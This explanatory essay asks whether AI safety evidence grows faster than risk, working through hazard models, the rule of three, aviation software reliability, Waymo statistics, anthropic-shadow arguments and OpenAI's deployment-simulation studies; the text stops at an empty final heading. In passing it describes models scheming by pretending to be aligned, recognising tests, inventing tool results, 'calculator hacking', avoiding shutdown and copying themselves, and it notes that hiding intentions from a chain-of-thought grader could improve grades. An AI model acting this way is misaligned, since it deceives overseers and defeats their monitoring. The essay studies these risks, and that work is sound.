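# Does safety evidence accumulate faster than risk during the transition to advanced AI?

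## What it means for evidence to grow faster than risk

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively stronger AI systems and using what developers learn from each release to make the next one safer. Its defenders hold that ordinary use exposes faults that laboratory work would miss, while the systems are still too weak for a fault to be disastrous. Critics answer that the danger grows faster than the learning, or that lessons from weak systems stop applying to strong ones. Much of the disagreement concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The central question is whether safety evidence accumulates faster than risk grows, and nobody has measured either rate well.

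### Where the argument comes from

In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for deploying AI gradually on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Most expert forecasts about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI thought planning without experience would be very hard. It preferred to put weaker systems into use, watch what happened and adjust. It expected this to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios and to give governments and the public time to react while the stakes were low. OpenAI attached two conditions. It wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, and it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, which it conceded could happen.

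A 2025 restatement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, contrasts two pictures of progress. In the first, AGI arrives in a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, and developers can only practice for it by treating present systems with more caution than their power seems to require. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. In the second, progress is continuous, the first AGI is one point in a series, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. On that view, the company wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Whether progress is continuous in the way the argument requires is disputed, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that insights from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones.

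By late 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were warning publicly that safety work might fall behind AI capabilities. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower capability growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

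Altman has not dropped the older strategy. In 2026 he described OpenAI's approach as iterative deployment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This changes the emphasis, because developers would have to produce part of the evidence before capabilities advance.

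### Evidence that reveals danger, and knowledge that reduces it

Safety-relevant evidence is any observation that changes a well-informed estimate of how likely a system is to cause serious harm, or that shows how to make harm less likely. The volume of use is a poor measure of this evidence, because another million routine chatbot conversations may not change the estimate, while a single log of an AI agent using a password without permission could change it a lot.

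The two halves of that definition describe different abilities. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to track and forecast danger "risk evaluation" and the ability to develop new levels of capability safely "safety progress". He imagines explorers in a dark cave whose walls carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. A flashlight (risk evaluation) shows them where the slime is, and a heat-lamp (safety progress) melts it harmlessly. They also need the discipline to stand still until the slime has melted, which Carlsmith calls "capability restraint". A brighter flashlight doesn't remove any slime, but it shows the explorers where to point the lamp. Carlsmith notes that risk evaluation and safety progress overlap, since making a system safe is closely tied to understanding when it is safe.

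OpenAI wrote in its November statement that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This is important evidence and should raise a well-informed estimate of the danger, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. Protection requires further work, which takes time and staff away from other projects. OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company halted a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to that work.

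So during a period of many discoveries, the estimated danger can rise while the actual danger stays the same. To know whether learning is growing faster than risk, we have to count the protection the discoveries lead to, which may come much later.

### A common unit

Safety evidence consists of logs, test results and papers, while risk is a probability, so comparing their growth requires a common unit. The usual choice is the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the examples below can use the same definition. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 after a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then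 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none happened earlier.

Two quantities determine the hazard. The unprotected hazard, b, is what a system of a given capability would pose if nobody applied any safety knowledge to it. Safety knowledge, S, is the stock of working methods and understanding that lowers the hazard, and its measure is the protection it provides. In symbols:

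h(t) = b(t) · exp(−S(t))

Each addition of ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard, so the number of halvings is S divided by ln 2. The equation is a simplified form of the one in Gan, who builds a full model of a developer's choices around it. Taking logarithms gives ln h = ln b − S, so the hazard falls only while S grows faster than ln b, which means that S must add halvings faster than b doubles.

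Because S is logarithmic, a steady number of halvings per year is enough to match exponential growth in the unprotected hazard. That is encouraging for defenders of iterative deployment, though the tenth halving may take more work than the first. The equation also assumes that knowledge stays useful. If a method halves the hazard of this year's model but fails on next year's, it no longer counts toward S.

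Suppose that b, the unprotected hazard, doubles every 4 months and that new knowledge halves the hazard every 6 months. After a year, b has risen eightfold and knowledge has cut the hazard by a factor of four, so the hazard has doubled. It keeps doubling every 12 months, even though researchers learn something useful each year. If the rates are swapped, so that b doubles every 6 months and knowledge halves the hazard every 4 months, the hazard halves every 12 months. Both cases in the table start from a hazard of 1 percent a month.

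| | Danger grows faster | Knowledge grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected hazard doubles every | 4 months | 6 months |
| Knowledge halves the hazard every | 6 months | 4 months |
| Monthly hazard after 12 months | 2% | 0.5% |
| Monthly hazard after 24 months | 4% | 0.25% |
| Chance of catastrophe within 24 months | 41% | 12% |
| Chance of catastrophe ever, if the rates persist | certain | 16% |

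The 16 percent comes from adding up all the future hazard. A hazard that starts at 0.01 a month and halves every 12 months sums to 0.01 × 12 / ln 2, or about 0.173, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−0.173), or about 0.16. Half of the cumulative hazard falls in the first year. Safety knowledge grows faster than risk from the first day in this example, but the risk of catastrophe is still about one in six because the hazard starts high and takes time to decline. If it started at 0.1 percent a month, the same rates would give a total risk of under 2 percent.

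Protection can outgrow danger forever and still fail to prevent catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a paper on technology in general, defines the probability of survival as exp(−X), where X is the area under the hazard curve from now on. Survival is possible only if that area is finite. In one of the paper's examples, the dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while protective policies and tools multiply the hazard by (1 + t)^−2, so the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is below 1, the area is finite. If k is between 1 and 2, protection still outgrows danger and the hazard keeps falling, but too slowly for the area to be finite, so catastrophe is certain.

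In 2023, OpenAI said it wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, but a rising ratio is not enough to make the hazard fall. If danger doubles every 4 months and knowledge halves it every 12, the ratio is one third and the hazard doubles twice a year. If researchers then double their pace, so that knowledge halves the danger every 6 months, the ratio rises to two thirds, as OpenAI wanted, but the hazard still doubles once a year. The hazard falls only when the ratio exceeds one.

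All these rates are invented for illustration. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and the growth of b is no easier to observe. The equation specifies what would have to be measured and, in the meantime, rules out some bad inferences.

### State hazard and step hazard

The unprotected hazard has two sources, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence* (2014). State hazard builds up with time spent in a condition, so slower development adds to it. In the example from EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step hazard comes from moving from one condition to the next and generally does not depend on how long the move takes, so slower development does not generally add to it.

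For AI, state hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability. It accumulates because each additional month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. Suppose the current model carries a state hazard of 0.5 percent a month and moving to its successor adds a single step hazard of 3 percent. If the move takes 6 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06. If it takes 12 months, the total is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. Slowing down therefore increases the total hazard unless people use the extra time to learn something that lowers the step hazard or exposure to the state hazard.

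Writers on AI disagree about the mix of one-time and ongoing risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of artificial superintelligence as a single dangerous event, after which total risk probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent others. On that view, delay is harmful mainly because it prolongs exposure to other threats. Gan counts both kinds of risk and, for lack of data, splits them evenly in his numerical scenario. The single-event view fits a sudden jump to superintelligence better than it fits a series of widely used models, each able to do some harm for as long as it runs.

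The mix of state and step risk also determines how much evidence from use can reduce the total. Developers can use what they learn from monitoring a released model to lower the state risk over its remaining months in service. That evidence comes too late to reduce the risk of the step that produced the model, and it can reduce the risk of the next step only if it still applies to the successor.

### Three claims that sound alike

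People who say that safety learning is keeping ahead may mean that evidence of all kinds is growing faster than danger. This is the easiest claim to support and the least informative. In 2023, OpenAI expected deployment to help answer questions including how to combat bias and deal with job displacement. The answers are valuable, but they count toward S only to the extent that they make a catastrophe less likely.

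A stronger claim is that evidence about the severe failures is growing faster than the danger of those failures. This can be false even when the claim about total evidence is true, because each kind of catastrophe has its own hazard and the total is their sum. For example, catastrophic misuse by humans and loss of control over AI might each start at 0.5 percent a month. Misuse is easy to observe, knowledge about it accumulates quickly, and its hazard halves every year. Loss of control gives few warnings, and its hazard doubles every year. After three years, misuse contributes about 0.06 percent a month and loss of control 4 percent, so loss of control makes up nearly all of the total hazard, however much evidence about misuse has accumulated.

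The most important claim for a decision is that enough evidence will arrive before anyone needs it. A favorable rate does not settle whether it will. In the better column of the table, the hazard starts at 1 percent a month and halves every year. If 0.1 percent a month is the most anyone should accept, reaching that limit takes 40 months. If a system capable of irreversible harm arrives in 24 months, the hazard will still be two and a half times the limit, even though every trend is favorable.

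In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) draws a related distinction in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a misaligned system could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe. But he rejects the idea that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand, and points to toy models of alignment failure and to standards for understanding a model's inner workings that researchers cannot yet meet. He worries that companies will have too little incentive to solve alignment, because they will probably be able to build valuable products without doing so. Failures usually force engineers to fix what is broken, but here they may not do so until it is too late. Developers could therefore go ahead without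 collecting the evidence available to them.

Advocates of pacing disagree about how much time is "enough". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reads Amodei as believing that the right choices can make the risks very small without much reliance on international agreement. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI speeding up the research.

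## How much trouble-free use shows that a severe failure is rare

The most common evidence that a released model is safe is that people have used it a great deal and nothing terrible has happened. The strength of this evidence depends on what one counts, and for the worst failures it is usually much weaker than one would expect from the number of uses.

### The rule of three

Assume that every use of a system carries the same chance p of a severe failure, and that the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on another. The chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to exp(−np) when p is small. Setting exp(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3. So after n clean uses, with 95 percent confidence:

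p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The confidence level means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The rule gives only an upper bound on the plausible rate, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. A single failure among the n uses raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

If people have used an AI model 3 billion times without a severe failure, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at one in a billion per use. But most of those uses gave the model no chance to fail severely. For example, a model can't sabotage anyone's servers when it is suggesting recipes and has no server access. If only one use in 10 million offered an opportunity for the severe failure, the model had 300 opportunities, and the bound is 3/300, or one in 100 per opportunity.

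The two bounds agree, since one in 100 times one in 10 million is one in a billion. But when opportunities become more common, the bound per use may no longer hold, even if the model's propensity, meaning how often it misbehaves when it has the opportunity, stays the same. For example, companies might start giving the model passwords and control of their systems, so that one use in 10,000 offers an opportunity. The next 3 billion uses would then contain 300,000 opportunities. The clean record is compatible with one failure per 100 opportunities, which would produce 3,000 severe failures.

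### What the rule assumes

Under the rule, a use counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If people notice one failure in ten, 3 billion apparently clean uses count as only 300 million, and the bound is ten times weaker. Some AI failures are easy to miss, such as a subtle flaw that a model plants in a large body of code. A model that was scheming, which means pretending to be aligned in order to pursue other goals later, would have a clean record until it stopped pretending.

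The uses also have to resemble the situations in which a severe failure could happen. A year of trouble-free customer-service chats is little evidence that a model would be safe in control of a data center, and good laboratory results may be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for AI. In a company with a thousand employees, one may commit fraud while the rest stay honest. But a thousand copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so whatever makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail in the same circumstances. The rule still holds if those circumstances occur at random among users, but not if they reach every copy at once, as a date, a major news event or a new instruction from the developer might.

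In that case, billions of uses before the event show only that it has not happened yet. The trials to count are the occasions on which it could have happened. If there is one such occasion a day, a year without the event contains 365 trials, and the upper bound on its chance is 3/365, or about 0.8 percent a day, however many uses there were. A failure with that daily chance would have a 95 percent chance of happening within the following year.

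The same arithmetic applies to an AI catastrophe. None has occurred in the four years (48 months) since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, which puts an upper bound of 3/48, or about 6 percent, on the monthly hazard. Even this bound assumes that the hazard is constant, which is doubtful while models are becoming more capable.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over safety-critical work in aircraft. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could confirm that software is that reliable.

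They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the software run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that it will survive a further time t is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 100 is 91 percent, another 1,000 is 50 percent, and another 10,000 is 9 percent. The chance is always 50 percent for a further period as long as the record so far, so an observer who wants a 50 percent chance of a billion more hours without failure must first see a billion, which would take a single copy of the software about 114,000 years.

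These odds are better than the rule of three might suggest, because the formula averages over all the failure rates that could have produced the record, while the rule uses the highest plausible one. With either method, engineers face the same gap between what they need to know and what they can observe.

The observer can close the gap only by starting with strong confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a person who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Past success with the same development method is a possible but weak source of such confidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no initial opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a developer who has released ten models without disaster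 has an 11 in 12 chance of avoiding one with the eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini thought the formula was probably too generous, because it treats each new product as another trial of the same kind.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that show up often are found and fixed first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long period of running without failure.

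In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, the expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli then checked whether repairs could shorten the wait. They used an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from six programs and measured the failure rate after each removal. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to under 0.001 after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the projected time to find the last necessary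 bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions outvote a faulty one. This works if the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini reported experiments in which it improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if failures had been independent. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Plans to have one AI model catch another's failures may have the same limitation.

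Butler and Finelli did find one kind of system for which testing is feasible, one that acts rarely in service but runs quickly in tests. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 16 days. This exception doesn't cover flight control, where inputs arrive ten times a second. AI developers are closer to it, because opportunities for severe misconduct are rare in ordinary use but testers can stage thousands of them. In the earlier example, 3,000 staged opportunities without misconduct would bound the propensity at one in 1,000, a tenth of the bound from 3 billion ordinary uses. This gain depends on the model behaving the same way in staged opportunities as in real ones.

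### Driverless taxis

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their analysis. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to GlobalSpec. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

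They calculated that a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would need about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, roughly the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. But customers would probably already be using a fleet that large, so most of the evidence would come after release.

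By the end of June 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It reported 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers had in those areas, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. In Waymo's more detailed data, which cover 220.6 million miles through March 2026, its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers. That is about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

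Waymo says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, so it does not report one separately. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died in them, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. To fill part of the gap, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

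Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and pools miles from many software versions, so it is better evidence about the service as a whole than about the latest release. The company assesses new versions separately before putting them on the road. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' reservation that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

By the rule of three, the failure-free record needed to bound the failure rate varies widely with the target rate. Each row in the table gives the record needed for one target.

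| Target rate | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles | 13 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| One catastrophic aircraft failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |
| An AI catastrophe hazard of 0.1 percent a month | 3,000 months (250 years) |

Larger fleets of cars or aircraft accumulate miles or flight hours faster, but running more copies of an AI model does not make months pass faster, so no developer can reach the figure in the last row. Waymo could also compare its record with that of human drivers and keep counting after each crash.

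### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A count of failures ignores the uses that came close to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question that usually draws a refusal may draw a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to predict failures that had not yet appeared. They call a query's chance of producing the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63 percent.

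The researchers estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set of a few hundred or a thousand queries, then convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They calculate the share of queries that exceed each score. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the logarithm of that share should fall roughly in a straight line at the highest scores for a wide class of distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score at which the share reaches one in 90,000 is the forecast for the worst query among 90,000.

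To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and put them to several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings for the worst query, including some with only 100 evaluation queries, 72 percent did. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

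The average error in those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but tiny probabilities matter in a deployment of billions of queries.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for a model and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the harder cases, where no instructions in the evaluation set made the bad answer the more likely one, the error rose to 0.14. The researchers caution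 that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

This method improves on counting clean uses because it can give a warning before the first failure, but it has been tried only over a limited range. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, while deployed models handle billions a day. The forecast queries also came from the same source as the evaluation queries, whereas real attackers adapt and users find new things to do. Finally, the method can only extrapolate a tendency that is already faintly visible in the evaluation. If a model misbehaves only in response to an event that no test query contains, the ten highest scores will show no sign of it.

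### Reading safety from survival

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates of the worst risks are biased because observers can never find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. History will therefore look safer than it was.

In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a catastrophe had a 50 percent chance of happening in some past period, and humanity had a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 avoid the catastrophe and 5 of the other 50 survive it. People therefore remain in 55 worlds, and only 5 of those, or 9 percent, have the catastrophe in their past. Anyone who takes 9 percent as the risk underestimates it by a factor of 5.5. In general, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, where P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, and it grows without limit as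 Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerator experiments are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with greater energy for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to record it. They prefer an estimate by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the ages of planets to avoid this problem and still found the natural risk to be extremely low.

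Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence of a low extinction risk. Suppose two kinds of world are equally common at the start, one with a 1 percent chance of extinction each century and the other with a 50 percent chance. After ten centuries, about 90 percent of the safer worlds still have people, but only 0.1 percent of the dangerous ones do. Someone alive then should be almost certain that they live in a safer world. Thomas accepts that past catastrophes are rarer in surviving worlds than the true rate would suggest. But long survival also makes a low rate more likely, and he argues that the two effects cancel, so the historical frequency is a fair guide to the true rate.

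Thomas compares the situation to a man who flips a coin to find out whether it is biased, while his dog sometimes barks at heads. This time the dog never barks. Once the man has counted the heads, the silence gives him no further information about the coin, so he should trust his count. Similarly, Thomas thinks the fact that no past eruption killed everyone is no reason to distrust the count of eruptions. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argues against correcting risk estimates for the effect, though its author says they are extremely uncertain.

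The dispute is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues in effect take it as given, so the absence of a past extinction is guaranteed and uninformative. Thomas treats long survival as something that might not have happened, which makes his argument more convincing. We ordinarily learn from facts that we could not have observed to be false, as when a patient who wakes from an operation concludes that it was probably not very dangerous.

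Whether Thomas or Ćirković and colleagues are right matters less for AI than for asteroids or volcanoes, where the record covers millions of years. If Thomas is right, four years without an AI catastrophe count as ordinary evidence of safety, but they are still consistent with a risk of about 6 percent a month. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, those years are no evidence about a catastrophe that would kill everyone, though they are still evidence about a loss of control that some people would survive.

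## What monitored use of AI models has revealed

There have been no AI catastrophes to count, but models in use fail in smaller ways every day. To learn from these failures, a developer has to record what its models do, choose a sample to examine, and separate harmful behavior from harmless behavior. It can lose evidence at each step. The result may be a rate, such as 35 incidents per 100,000 responses, or a kind of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

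### From conversations to rates

OpenAI has published the fullest public account of the process. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI learn from their data, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. They left out temporary chats, chats with attached files, business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, other companies' software built on the models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The rates they report therefore describe ordinary chatting and exclude most of the work in which a model can change other computer systems.

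Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the last response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, help with violence or encouragement of delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished an unfinished task. For those nine, the grader also read the graded model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model could therefore get a better grade if it stopped writing down its intentions, even if its behavior did not improve.

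### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Ordinary monitoring finds a failure only after release. Williams and colleagues tried to find failures earlier with a method they call Deployment Simulation. They take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. Graders then measure the share of bad responses, which is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders measure the real rate, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

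The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The table shows some of the final forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
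|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.4 and earlier releases were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

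Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict which misbehaviors would become more common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that covers only forbidden content and is built from real prompts that had drawn bad responses. Over three releases, the rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent).

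Thirteen cases is a small sample, and extremism accounts for much of the difference. The older test's extremism prompts drew no violations from any of the models, so it wrongly predicted no change in all three extremism cases. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the older test in 7 out of 10.

A cruder forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but they can't tell in advance which categories will change a lot, and so which forecast to trust.

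The largest error was in the last row of the table, for a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live service rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main difference.

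Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in this traffic. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. The researchers showed this in retrospect and call it limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers assumed that the audit catches every new behavior that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. If so, GPT-5.4 probably had no new failure more common than about 3 in 100,000 responses.

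Models often recognize ordinary tests as tests, but the replayed conversations were also harder to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all of the ordinary tests.

AI agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, run programs and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' replies, using 120,000 recorded Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to some services, the figure rose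 to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. This shows that the simulated sessions look real, but not that forecasts based on them are correct. OpenAI used the method to assess GPT-5.5 before release and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### Rare failures and new uses

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times a day. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Developers can lower the limit by simulating more conversations. Williams and colleagues also suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for it.

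More computing power will not help forecast behavior in uses that do not exist yet, because the replayed conversations contain what people asked of an older model, and people ask for different things once a model can do more. The GPT-5 models were closely related, and the researchers warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden change in capabilities. They also regenerated only one response per conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments with chats, but a single response cannot show what an agent would do over a day of unsupervised work.

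### What outsiders can check

Only a developer has recent conversations with its own models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who used older OpenAI models for free and agreed to publication. The researchers had newer models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

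Rates predicted from the public conversations were within a factor of about three of real rates on average, and GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these conversations at roughly the rate seen in real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. But in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest; old chats contain little of the long, tool-using work in which agents fail.

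Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Ordinary chats could therefore reveal something about dangerous tendencies, or common, minor faults could largely determine Petri's overall scores. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right, and the second would make both rankings much less informative about catastrophe.

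Outsiders can therefore make a forecast from public data, but they need the developer's private records to check it. Even the evidence that WildChat is a usable substitute comes from OpenAI's comparison of it with conversations that nobody else can see.

### OpenAI's long-running model

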